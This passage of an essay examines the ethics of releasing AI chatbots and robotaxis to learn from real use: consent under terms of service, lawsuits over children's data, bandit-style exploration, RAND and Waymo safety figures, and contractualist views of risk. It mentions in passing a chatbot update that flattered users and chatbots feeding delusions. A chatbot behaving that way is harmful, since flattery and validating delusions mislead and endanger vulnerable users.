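A test that counted harm would have been better, but it might still have missed rare, severe cases. Suppose a new version causes one user in every 100,000 to plan suicide in its first week. A release to 500 million people would affect 5,000 of them, while a trial on 1 percent of those users, or five million people, would affect 50. But by OpenAI's estimate, about 7,500 of every five million users show signs of suicidal planning in any week, and that count would commonly vary by 80 or 90 through chance alone. The company could correctly compare the trial group with users of the old version, see no difference and release the new one to everyone.

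## Whether users and non-users have consented

Medical ethics sets a higher standard for consent than accepting terms of service when opening an account, which a company accused of experimenting on its users can cite as their agreement. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) lists three conditions for valid consent that bioethicists have emphasised since the 1970s: the person is capable of deciding, has adequate information and chooses voluntarily. Adequate information requires both disclosure and understanding, since a doctor can disclose a risk to a patient who doesn't understand it. The Nuremberg and Helsinki codes also let research subjects leave, so there are five tests in all: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and the right to withdraw.

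### What people accept when they sign up

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) on 8 October 2025. The table compares the standard versions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "Any use of outputs from our service is at your sole risk" | Use is "solely at your own risk" |
| Limit on what the company pays | The user's payments over 12 months or $100, whichever is greater | The user's payments over six months or $100, whichever is greater |
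| Training on conversations | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out, with two exceptions |
| Minimum age | 13, with a parent's permission until 18 | 18, or higher where local law requires |
| Leaving | At any time | At any time |

The liability limits apply only as far as the law allows. Where they do apply, someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Someone on a free plan could recover at most $100 from either company. OpenAI also requires private arbitration for most disputes, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account.

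European users get better terms than American users. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* commits the company to "reasonable skill and care" and lets users go to their local courts. The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) keeps the company liable for death or injury caused by its negligence. Users in both places face much the same failures, so the difference lies in what the law lets a company disclaim. These clauses determine who pays for a failure, but they give users little idea of what failures to expect.

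### An ordinary adult

The case of the woman who asked a chatbot about ibuprofen and her father's blood thinner is fairly easy, because OpenAI's terms cover what happened to her by warning that answers may be wrong and should not replace professional advice. But the terms don't warn that a chatbot may flatter people, feed a delusion or become less safe as a conversation grows longer. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the last of these weaknesses in August 2025, four months before the terms took effect, so it can't excuse that omission by saying the risk was unknown.

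Many users have probably never read the warnings in an AI company's terms. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five AI companies and noted that people tend not to read such documents, which are often too complex for them to follow. Even the researchers had trouble working out which of Google's policies applied to its Gemini chatbot. They also noted that OpenAI sends a mixed message. Its service terms exclude diagnosis and treatment as intended uses, yet in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Users who have seen the product but haven't read the terms will reasonably assume that medical questions are welcome.

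The other three tests are easier to meet. The user is a competent adult. She used the chatbot voluntarily, since she could have phoned a pharmacist instead. She couldn't negotiate the terms, but people also buy train tickets voluntarily without being able to negotiate the terms. She can close her account at any time.

### Agreeing to training

One click on "Continue" can be taken as agreement to three things: using the product, letting the company train on the conversations, and being exposed to failures nobody has discovered yet. The woman's consent to the first is reasonably good, but her consent to the second is weaker because both companies treat silence as agreement.

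EPIC, an American privacy group, wants to reverse that default. In early 2026, it and two other organisations published a model bill that would require companies to get adults' affirmative consent before training on what they type, and would ban training on minors' input. Legislators have introduced the bill in several states.

Even when a user has opted out, Anthropic still trains on a conversation if the user rates an answer in it or the company flags it for safety review. These conversations are among the most likely to contain a failure, so the opt-out is weakest for the conversations that could teach the developer most. A company that couldn't study its worst conversations would struggle to prevent more of them, which is a serious reason for the exceptions. But a user who presses thumbs-down to complain may not realise that she is letting the company train on the whole conversation.

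Consent to training is also hard to define. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who agrees to let a company use recordings for audiobooks. The trained model could later produce hate speech or financial advice in the same voice, and the actor could not have considered every such use beforehand. People also cannot easily withdraw consent, because their data's influence stays in the model's parameters. If the woman opts out next year, the company can leave out her future conversations, but it would have to retrain the model to remove the influence of the earlier ones.

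Other people may have read her conversations by then. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of letting outside companies review conversations without users' consent. The woman also typed in her father's medical details. Under OpenAI's terms, she promised she had every permission needed to do so, but her father may not know she shared them.

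### Agreeing to risks that nobody knows

A developer can't list failures it hasn't discovered. Van de Poel contrasts this with most clinical research, where doctors usually know a treatment's possible effects even if they are unsure how likely they are. With a new technology, some of the information a rational person would want before agreeing may not exist.

According to Pistilli and Trevelin, consent traditionally assumes that the use is specific, foreseeable and reversible. That would rule out consent to unspecified risks, which seems too strict. A climber on an unclimbed route accepts dangers she couldn't name, and her guide does not wrong her if a rock comes loose. But she knows that the route is new and roughly how bad a fall could be, and she would have a complaint if her guide had known about the loose rock and kept quiet.

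A chatbot user could consent to the risk of unknown failures on similar terms. The company would have to tell her that the model is new, what it has and hasn't tested, which serious harms people have linked to earlier versions, and how it will warn her about new ones. This information would fit on one screen. Anthropic provides some of it by calling language models "frontier technologies that are still improving in accuracy, reliability and safety". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states plainly in its terms that it finds some failures by watching what happens to users, although OpenAI publicly gives this as a reason for releasing its models.

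An agreement like this would also have to stop covering any important failure once the company learned about it. People who signed up before August 2025 may have accepted that ChatGPT could fail in ways nobody knew about. Once OpenAI knew that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, their agreement no longer covered that failure.

### Children and the October 2026 lawsuits

On 13 October 2026 a parent in Hawaii filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on behalf of two children, aged 12 and 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the complaint alleges that a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue", and that OpenAI does not contact the parents. It also alleges that OpenAI builds a profile of each child and trains its models on the data. No court has ruled on these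 allegations.

The girl allegedly started in February with questions about dinner and homework. Later she sent selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked what a normal weight was for her age. Her brother allegedly used ChatGPT for schoolwork and relationship advice, and uploaded photographs of himself and his surroundings. Maxwell (2026), in *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data*, reports that the complaint blames the chatbot's memory, follow-up questions and mirroring of how users write for drawing out more and more sensitive details.

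The plaintiffs cite a California rule that a minor's claim to have a parent's consent does not count as consent, and another that limits the contracts minors can make. They conclude that the terms, including the arbitration clause, are void for anyone who accepted them before turning 18. They want a share of OpenAI, or its value in cash, in proportion to the data each child supplied. By their own account, nobody has asked a California court to apply these laws to an AI company before, so the result is hard to predict.

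Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the next day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also allege that it collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to identify which users were children. OpenAI disputes the allegations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reported that the company replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers. Those include ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August. According to Maxwell, OpenAI has also argued that lawsuits could push teenagers towards services with fewer protections.

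A child's click on "agree" is poor evidence of consent, whatever the courts decide about the contract. If the allegations are right, the girl was too young under OpenAI's own rules, and she began by using a homework helper and later confided in it about her body. A parent's signature would only partly solve this, because parents would learn no more from the terms than anyone else does. Strictly requiring one would also shut out a 16-year-old who wants advice about a violent father.

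### Adults in crisis, workers and non-users

A man can open a chatbot account while he is well and become psychotic a year later. He may then be unable to weigh a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, because he may have the delusion that only the chatbot tells him the truth. If he were in a clinical trial, the doctor running it would stop relying on his signed consent at that point. A chatbot company can't examine him, but it already uses software to check for signs of distress, and it could treat those signs as a reason to stop relying on his earlier consent.

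This doesn't mean the company should cut him off, since many people in a crisis can still make decisions and some have nobody else to talk to. It could instead use his conversations only to protect him until he is well enough to be asked about other uses. Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations works against this limit, because the company may well flag a conversation about suicide or a delusion.

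Workers may not be free to refuse an AI tool. Suppose an insurer accepts a chatbot provider's contract and requires its clerks to summarise claims with the chatbot. A clerk who objects may lose her job, so her use of the tool is weak evidence of consent, even if she has read and understood all the terms. If she opened a personal account with her work email address, both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to link it to her employer's account, after which an administrator may be able to read what she wrote. Employers often impose tools on their staff, usually without much harm. But because the insurer made the choice, it should test the tool first and let clerks report its mistakes without taking the blame for them.

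Non-users have not consented. The women whom Grok's users undressed in images had at most accepted X's terms to post photographs, and the children getting off a school bus in Austin had not accepted Waymo's terms. A company's rules against misuse bind only the people who use its product. Non-users' one advantage is that they haven't accepted a $100 limit on liability or an arbitration clause.

### The objection that everyone would have a veto

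If a company needed the consent of every person it might harm, any one of them could stop it, however large the benefits to everyone else. Van de Poel takes this objection from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Suppose a robotaxi company needs consent from each of a million residents, and each is 99.999 percent likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is about one in 22,000. The company might also be unable to identify everyone it needs to ask, because visitors use the roads too.

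This is a good objection to requiring everyone's consent to collective risks, where nobody can be protected unless the activity stops for everyone. Van de Poel gives the examples of a nuclear meltdown and a chemical plant explosion, and contrasts them with largely individual risks, such as those from nanoparticles in sunscreen. Many of a chatbot's risks to its own users are individual in this sense. A user who refuses to try a new model doesn't prevent anyone else from using it, so OpenAI can't use the objection to justify not asking for her consent.

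The objection doesn't excuse xAI either, even though the women in Grok's images were non-users. xAI could have let each of them refuse edits to her own photographs while Grok went on editing pictures of people who had agreed. It applies much better to robotaxis, or to AI agents that might break into any computer on the internet.

### Approval by others and a say in the trial

Martin and Schinzinger tried to preserve informed consent by letting a group consent for many people with similar interests and a similar exposure to risk. Van de Poel asks whether the group must be unanimous. If so, every member has a veto again. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent, since the outvoted members have not agreed.

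He therefore replaces individual consent with four of his sixteen conditions: information (10), democratic approval (11), influence over the experiment (12) and a right to withdraw (13). Democratic approval alone would let a majority sacrifice a few people for its own benefit. The rights to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it, along with his conditions on fairness, are partly meant to prevent that.

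Democratic approval came late, if at all, in the cases here. The eight attorneys general are elected, but they went to court almost four years after ChatGPT appeared. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at busy times only after its cars had begun passing stopped buses. Under condition 11, a public body would have decided whether the cars could drive near schools before they did so. But an elected body can be slow or badly informed, and it may give in to the loudest opponents of a technology that would save lives.

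Chatbot users have some influence. Complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the flattering update of April 2025 within days. But a thumbs-down only gives information to the company, which still makes the decision. Meeting condition 12 would take more, such as a panel of users and people close to them who could demand a pause.

### Whether people can leave

In a drug trial, a patient who withdraws can usually go back to the standard treatment. A ChatGPT user who disliked the April update could not keep the previous version, so she had to accept the new model or stop using ChatGPT. OpenAI gives users a similar choice when it changes its terms: "If you do not agree to the changes, you must stop using our Services." It promises at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm the user.

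Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners can easily stop, but stopping is harder for a clerk whose job depends on it or a person who has confided in the same companion for a year. Companies have also added language models to email programs, document readers and academic publishers' websites, as Davidson and colleagues describe. Someone who closes her ChatGPT account may encounter the same model when she asks her bank about a payment, without knowing whose it is. If the bank has closed its telephone line, she can avoid the model only by changing banks.

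People have a real right to leave only if leaving ends most of their exposure and they can bear the consequences. Companies that build services on these models could do a good deal to protect that right by telling users which model they are using and keeping the option of dealing with a person, but this would do little for people who encounter the risk in the street.

### When asking would spoil the study

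A company sometimes has strong reasons not to ask for consent. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Meta on accounts suspected of scraping, the automated copying of other people's data. In the main Instagram test, in autumn 2023, Meta randomly divided nearly 1.1 million suspect accounts into two groups. Fixed rules handled one group. For the other, a learning system predicted the effects of each possible response, from doing nothing to disabling the account, and chose among them. Over two weeks, the learning system cut a weighted measure of scraping by 59 percent, with no significant worsening in how many days people used Instagram or how often they reported a problem.

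The researchers could not tell in advance whom the software would suspect, so they would have had to ask every user for consent or interrupt suspects at the moment of action. They feared that people who knew about a security study would behave differently, and that those who agreed would differ from those who refused. Asking would also have warned the scrapers. Meta's internal reviewers decided that everyone had accepted terms of service that covered investigations of suspicious activity, and that this was transparent enough.

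That last step is weak for the same reasons that clicking to accept a chatbot's terms is weak, but the other steps are serious. The people who would have benefited most from a consent form were the ones copying other users' data. Skipping the experiment would not have spared innocent suspects either, because under Instagram's older rules their accounts could only be disabled or left alone.

Innocent people were certainly at risk. The software was right about more than 90 percent of the accounts it flagged, but it could have wrongly suspected up to about 109,000 accounts in the Instagram test. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the system may penalise some honest "power users" because they behave so much like automated accounts, and that there are too few of them to noticeably change the overall results. A company that doesn't ask people for consent should at least check separately on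 groups too small to show up in its averages, give them a quick way to appeal, and tell everyone afterwards what it did. Wilson and colleagues also concede that nobody has rigorously tested their assumptions about how asking for consent would distort the results.

These reasons mostly don't apply to a new chatbot. Its users are not trying to evade the company, which can ask for their consent when they log in. OpenAI has already recruited volunteers for one study and promised voluntary trials before some releases. The worry about who agrees to take part still applies, because people in the middle of a psychotic episode are unlikely to volunteer, and a trial without them could make a dangerous model look safe.

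## Whether the safety of later users can justify harm to earlier ones

A company that can't get consent from everyone it puts at risk may still argue that a release protects more people than it hurts. Suppose people use a chatbot a million times a day and one use in 100,000 harms someone, which means ten people are harmed each day. The company needs four days to install a fix that prevents 80 percent of these failures, and by then 40 people have been harmed. Over the following year, the fix spares eight people a day, or 2,920 people.

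The fix spared 73 people for each person harmed, but the company could have made the same fix without harming anyone if a test had found the fault before release.

| What the company does | Harmed in the first four days | Harmed in the next 365 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the chatbot and never fixes it | 40 | 3,650 | 3,690 |
| Releases it and fixes it after four days | 40 | 730 | 770 |
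| Tests for four days, finds the fault, releases the fixed version | 0 | 730 | 730 |

The figure of 2,920 comes from a comparison with never fixing the fault, which no company proposes. Compared with a successful test, the early release injures 40 more people without preventing any other injuries. It also gives people four extra days of use, or four million answers, so it causes one extra injury for every 100,000 answers that people would otherwise have waited for.

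Real tests often take longer than four days, and they miss some faults. If testing takes D days and has probability q of finding the fault, it spares 40q people on average and postpones D million uses. A ten-day test with a 50% chance of finding the fault postpones 500,000 uses for each person it spares. A year-long test with a 10% chance postpones about 91 million uses per person spared. At some point the loss from delay outweighs the harm that testing prevents, and that point comes much sooner if the product itself prevents injuries.

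Not all of the 40 contributed to the lesson, either. Suppose the company needed five reports to recognise the fault, which took half a day, and another three and a half days to write and install the fix. Then the other 35 people came to harm while engineers worked on the fix. If the company had withdrawn the chatbot once it recognised the fault, it would have harmed five people. If it had started with a tenth of the uses and left the chatbot running, it would have harmed eight or nine. The safety of later users can justify the harm to five people at most. The company needs another justification for harming the other 35, such as the value of an uninterrupted service.

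The sum also assumes that the fix lasts and that all the harms are equally severe, and neither is safe to assume.

### Exploration and regret

Computer scientists study a similar trade under the name of exploration, which means trying an option with uncertain results in order to learn, at a possible cost to the person who gets it. In the standard version, called a multi-armed bandit after the slot machine, an algorithm chooses one of several options in each round and observes a reward. It can exploit, by choosing the option that looks best so far, or explore, by choosing another one to learn more about it. *Regret* measures what the algorithm loses by not knowing the best option from the start:

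Regret(T) = T · μ* − (expected total reward over T rounds),

where μ* is the average reward of the best option. If an old chatbot answers safely 99 percent of the time and a new one 97 percent, a company that tries the new one on 200 people and then goes back has a regret of 200 × 0.02, or four bad answers. Regret is a total, so it is the same whether those four answers went to four people or to one, and whether or not any of them benefited later.

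*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as an externality, a side effect that one party imposes on another. In its account, future users impose exploration on the current user, since the only reason to give that user an option that looks worse is to learn something for the people who come later.

A *greedy* algorithm always picks the option that looks best for the person at hand, so it never gives anyone a worse-looking option to benefit later users. But a few unlucky results can make a good option look bad. The algorithm then never picks that option again, so the mistake is never corrected and every later user may be worse off.

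Raghavan and colleagues proved that this problem largely disappears when users are varied enough. In their model, a list of numbers describes each option for each user, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights that are the same for everyone. If the numbers vary randomly, even by a small amount, a greedy algorithm, which gives each user the option that looks best, already produces enough information to work out the weights. It then does nearly as well, on average, as any other algorithm could. Its regret grows no faster than roughly the cube root of the number of users, whereas earlier work had guaranteed only the square root. For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the bound on regret from 1,000 to 100.

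They also studied how one group of users can affect another. In an example inspired by driving directions, a standard exploring algorithm called LinUCB kept a minority's total regret below a constant when it served only them. When it served the majority too, the minority's regret grew with the square root of the number of rounds. A slight change to the example reversed the result. No algorithm can match the better of the two outcomes in every case, so more data can sometimes make a system worse for some of its users, even though one policy is best for everybody in the model. The harm to the minority almost vanishes when the data is varied enough and the system uses the greedy algorithm.

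Chatbot users vary, which suggests that a company can learn a lot from ordinary use of the version it believes is best. A company that says someone has to take a risk so that others can learn should therefore explain why it couldn't learn the same thing from ordinary use.

But the proof also assumes that the algorithm observes the reward after each choice. A chatbot company may see a thumbs-up, but not whether somebody's father bled or somebody's delusion grew. OpenAI made a greedy choice when it released the flattering version that had won its A/B test. More varied users might not have helped, since many kinds of people like flattery.

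### People who learn from other people's losses

*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) studies several learners who face the same options. A self-reliant learner uses only its own results, while a free rider can also see what happened to others. The paper's examples include a drug company with access to its competitors' research and a diner who reads other people's restaurant reviews.

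A self-reliant learner can never stop exploring. An option that did badly in a few trials might still be the best one, and the learner can only grow more confident that it isn't by trying it again now and then. Jung and colleagues proved that any self-reliant strategy whose regret reliably grows more slowly than a certain rate must try every option a number of times at least proportional to log T. Each trial of a worse option adds to the learner's regret, so the regret keeps growing, though slowly. As T goes from a million rounds to a billion, its natural logarithm rises only from about 14 to 21. The free rider's regret, by contrast, stays below a fixed limit however long the process lasts.

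In the simplest setting, the free rider can copy the self-reliant learner's most frequent choice. It doesn't need to see the learner's results, because a self-reliant learner that does well in the long run must be choosing the best option most of the time.

Free riding is harder when people differ. The free rider must know what the others were like as well as how they fared, and must have characteristics close to a modest mixture of theirs. A student who asks a chatbot for help in English can benefit from its earlier failures with many similar students. Someone who writes in a language that few earlier users spoke may benefit much less, and may still have to explore years after the product came out.

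The charge of unfairness applies better to the drug companies than to later chatbot users. A drug company that waits for its competitors to make expensive mistakes avoids paying for those mistakes itself. A person who first used ChatGPT in 2026 did nothing to the people who used it in 2025, and someone had to use it first. The charge is more plausible when the same people are repeatedly the first users, or when the AI company keeps most of the gains from what it learned through harming them.

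### The cost of waiting for safer cars

The case for early release is strongest when, from the first day, a product prevents more harm than it causes. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a way to estimate the harm that delaying driverless cars would cause.

The model estimates how many people would die each year with and without driverless cars. Users must supply all the assumptions: how much people will drive, how safe conventional cars will become, when driverless cars will arrive, how quickly they will spread, whether they will make people travel more, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether existing cars can receive upgrades.

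*The Enemy of Good* compares a policy that allows sales of driverless cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios in that comparison.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
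| Safety at launch | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so even a small improvement in safety saves many lives once the cars are common.

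The difference of 520,000 lives averages 26,000 for each of the 20 years of delay. That is a powerful argument against a rule that keeps driverless cars off the market for decades, but a much weaker one against an extra test. If a company holds back one software release for two weeks to simulate encounters with school buses, its existing cars can keep driving, and adoption of the technology need not fall two weeks behind.

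The model also relies on the assumption that the safety of driverless cars improves faster when more of them are on the road. This is plausible, since the software improves by encountering new situations, but the rate of improvement is an input to the model. Kalra thought the right policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes, because a bad crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry and led to more deaths than either extreme would. RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded a robotics company and had earlier worked on Google's driverless cars, and said that neither he nor those companies had influenced the report.

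In RAND's comparison, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers already reduce the average risk in 2020, so it doesn't show that early users should suffer for the sake of later ones, though people often cite it for that purpose. The harder case would be a car that is 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers at launch but improves quickly because people use it. Such a car might also save lives by 2070, and a company that defends its failures by pointing to future users is arguing from something closer to this case.

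### What robotaxi records now show

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, the year RAND's early scenario begins. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas of five cities, adjusting for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, with about three compared with 58 expected from human drivers. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes that caused any injury. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers.

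*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the same conclusion. It compared human drivers with highly automated cars using crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and minor scrapes that a person would be unlikely to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction in all crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. The researchers could not calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

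The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. At the national average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state barred the company's cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026, after three of them drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said such incidents kept happening despite corrective action. Waymo said nobody was hurt and that it had restricted freeway driving elsewhere while it evaluated its performance.

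Most of the figures also combine every version of the software, so a fault in one release, such as the school-bus fault, may not show up in the total. Claims Journal also reports that federal regulators opened a separate investigation in January after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

Waymo cites RAND's work to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection, but its own record fits the stricter policies well. By the independent estimate, its cars were already about 80 percent better than human drivers at avoiding injury crashes between 2021 and 2024. If the same were true of deaths, they would have passed RAND's 75 percent threshold while the fleet was still small. Waymo had tested its cars on closed courses and in phases on public roads. Other companies might not be able to do the same, but Waymo's record suggests that a developer can meet a high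 standard before wide release without keeping its product off the market until 2040.

Chatbot companies can't yet make a comparable case, because they have no agreed human benchmark and outsiders can't calculate a rate of harm. People who don't use the product may also benefit less. A Waymo car that replaces a worse driver makes pedestrians safer even if they never ride in one, but people who never use a chatbot may get no benefit from it and still receive scam messages written with it.

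### Adding up everyone's gains and losses

When Altman says that the good people do with AI will far exceed the bad, he is adding up gains and losses across everyone. This kind of moral argument has three premises: an injury counts equally whoever suffers it, enough small benefits can outweigh a large harm, and people should choose the available option with the best total.

The last premise is demanding because a company can usually also test the product, release it to fewer users or roll it back. In the example of the 40, a company that accepts the premise has to show that delivering 100,000 answers four days sooner is worth an injury. It can't just compare the product's total good with its total harm.

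Suppose a serious injury lowers a person's well-being by 10,000 points, and a year's use of a chatbot raises the well-being of each of a million users by five points. The chatbot seriously injures one in 100,000 people, users and non-users alike. Among a million users and a million non-users, there are 20 injuries. The gains are five million points and the losses 200,000, so the total strongly favours release. The total would be the same if all 20 of the injured were non-users. The argument therefore gives non-users no special protection, although they bear a risk and get nothing in return.

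Many people also reject the premise that enough small benefits can always outweigh a large harm. A product that saved 100 million people one minute each would save about 190 years in total, more than two lifetimes, but few people would accept a stranger's death in exchange.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a compromise for companies that run language models. The company puts a price on failures that can reasonably be given one, such as a refund issued in error, and subtracts their expected cost from the value of the service. For each of the others, such as a severe clinical error, it sets a maximum probability that no amount of benefit can justify exceeding. This stops the company from accepting a risk of severe harm above the limit in exchange for benefits, but still allows that trade below it. With a limit of one in 100,000, a system that handles a million requests a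 day could cause ten severe errors daily, and the framework has no rule about who may suffer them.

### Whether the risk was a good bet for each person

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that people should act on principles they can justify to each person affected. They therefore compare individual complaints one at a time instead of adding up benefits and harms across people. On this view, a million people's mild inconvenience can't outweigh one person's death.

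When nobody knows who will be harmed, contractualists have to decide what each person may complain about. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) develops the *ex ante* view, on which a complaint depends on the person's prospects beforehand. In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is only enough money to produce one of two vaccines. The first is certain to save every child but will leave each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a one in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if doctors choose the second vaccine, but the ex ante view allows it because it is arguably the better bet for every child.

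A person who uses the imaginary chatbot once a day faces a four in 100,000 chance of harm before the fix. Over the following year, the fix reduces her risk from about 365 in 100,000 to 73. If the fault could only be discovered by releasing the chatbot, the early risk was worth taking for her. If four days of testing would have revealed it, she took that risk only to get the product four days sooner. She might gladly accept that if the harm was a bad recipe, but probably not if it was death, because her risk would have been about the same as an average American's risk of dying on the road over four months.

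The non-user's bet is worse, since he has no benefit to set against his risk. But the ex ante view favours the person with the strongest claim, even if the bet is bad for someone else. In the example with points, the non-user's expected loss is 10,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.1 points. A user who had to do without the chatbot would lose about five points. Her claim is stronger, so the company may release the chatbot even though this makes the non-user's prospects worse. If he is then injured, he can hardly appeal to those prospects, because her claim already outweighed them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation.

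The view has another difficulty, particularly for chatbots. One person in 100,000 comes to harm, but the risk may be spread very unevenly. Someone with an undiagnosed tendency to psychosis might have been in serious danger from her first long conversation. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that contractualists should discount complaints by objective risk, the chance of harm a person really faces, rather than by how likely the harm seems on the available evidence. On that version, the chatbot's risk to her far outweighed its likely benefit, even if nobody could have known it.

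The usual ex ante view could even give a company a reason not to find out who is likely to be harmed. As long as it doesn't know, each user has only a small complaint. Once it can identify the likely victims, their complaints may be strong enough to forbid the release. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that this gives weight to morally irrelevant information about people's identity. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* likewise concludes that contractualists should abandon the view, because it has consequences they would find very hard to accept. A defender could reply that a company has a separate duty to look for people at high risk. That seems right, and OpenAI already looks for signs of distress, but the duty needs a justification other than the bet.

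### The complaint of the person who comes to harm

*Ex post* contractualists judge a policy by what actually happens to each person. If a chatbot harms one user in every 100,000 and people use it a million times a day, someone will almost certainly be harmed within four days. The company can't name the victims in advance, but each will have a complaint about an injury rather than about a four in 100,000 risk.

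On this view, it especially matters what the company could have done instead of releasing the chatbot. If it could learn of the fault only through release, each of the 40 would have a complaint about an injury, but so would each of the 2,920 whom the fix later spares. These complaints are about equally strong, and many contractualists favor the larger group when complaints are equal. If a short test would have worked instead, the only people with a complaint against testing are those who would have had to wait for a chatbot. Their complaints are weak, and contractualists don't add them together, so the company should have tested.

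The injured user has a slightly weaker complaint than the injured non-user because she also benefited from the product. But five points of benefit barely reduce a loss of 10,000. The ex post view therefore protects both, while the ex ante view can leave the non-user with almost no complaint.

Ex post contractualism seems to forbid too much. If enough planes fly over enough houses, one will eventually crash and kill somebody on the ground, and that person's complaint looks stronger than any passenger's wish to get somewhere quickly. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the view as viable but recognises that it appears to rule out many valuable activities. One possible reply is to look for the person whom a ban would hurt most. Without road traffic, for example, someone would die waiting for an ambulance.

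This reply works well for driverless cars that are much safer than human drivers. A pedestrian whom a human driver would otherwise injure has as strong a complaint as one whom a Waymo car injures, and Waymo's figures suggest the first group is much larger. The reply works for a chatbot only if the chatbot prevents comparable harm. Some people may be alive because a chatbot talked them out of suicide, so the reply may help to defend chatbots in general. But it doesn't help to defend the flattering update, since people could have gone on using the previous version.

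Suikkanen proposes combining the two views by counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live with. Everyone who confided in a faulty chatbot would then have some complaint, even those who came away unhurt, but anyone who was harmed would have a much stronger one. This avoids the odd conclusion that a bad outcome adds nothing to a victim's complaint. It doesn't by itself settle how much weight to give each kind of complaint.

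### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson, the philosopher who warned that requiring universal consent would give everyone a veto, begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. If that right had no exceptions, nobody could drive or heat a house, so he allows people to impose a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. A driver may put her neighbours at slight risk because they may do the same to her, and because all of them benefit from being able to drive.

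Under this test, the practice has to work to each non-user's advantage, however much other people gain. But one unlucky victim is not enough to condemn it, though one can be enough on the ex post view.

Deployment can pass the test for a daily chatbot user if the company fixes the chatbot's faults and she stays long enough to benefit. Someone who tries it for four days and leaves gets the early risk without the later safety, as does a user whose language the fixes don't cover. Deployment can also pass for a pedestrian in Phoenix who never rides in a driverless taxi, because the cars appear to make the streets safer for her. It clearly fails for the women whom Grok's users undressed in images, because a better filter would only restore some of the protection they had before xAI introduced the feature.

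How strict the test is depends on how broadly the system is defined. Almost any risk to non-users will fail if the system includes only one product, but almost any risk can pass if it includes all of AI or the whole economy. OpenAI could then argue, for example, that the target of a chatbot-written scam also benefits from AI, perhaps through his bank's fraud detection or a future medicine.

A reasonable middle course is to count only the benefits that depend on taking the risk. A bank can detect fraud whether or not a chatbot company checks its product for scams before release, so better security at a scam target's bank doesn't justify skipping the check. Similarly, schoolchildren in Austin may well be safer on streets with more Waymo cars and fewer human drivers. But Waymo could have kept its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district asked, and the children would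 still have had most of that benefit.

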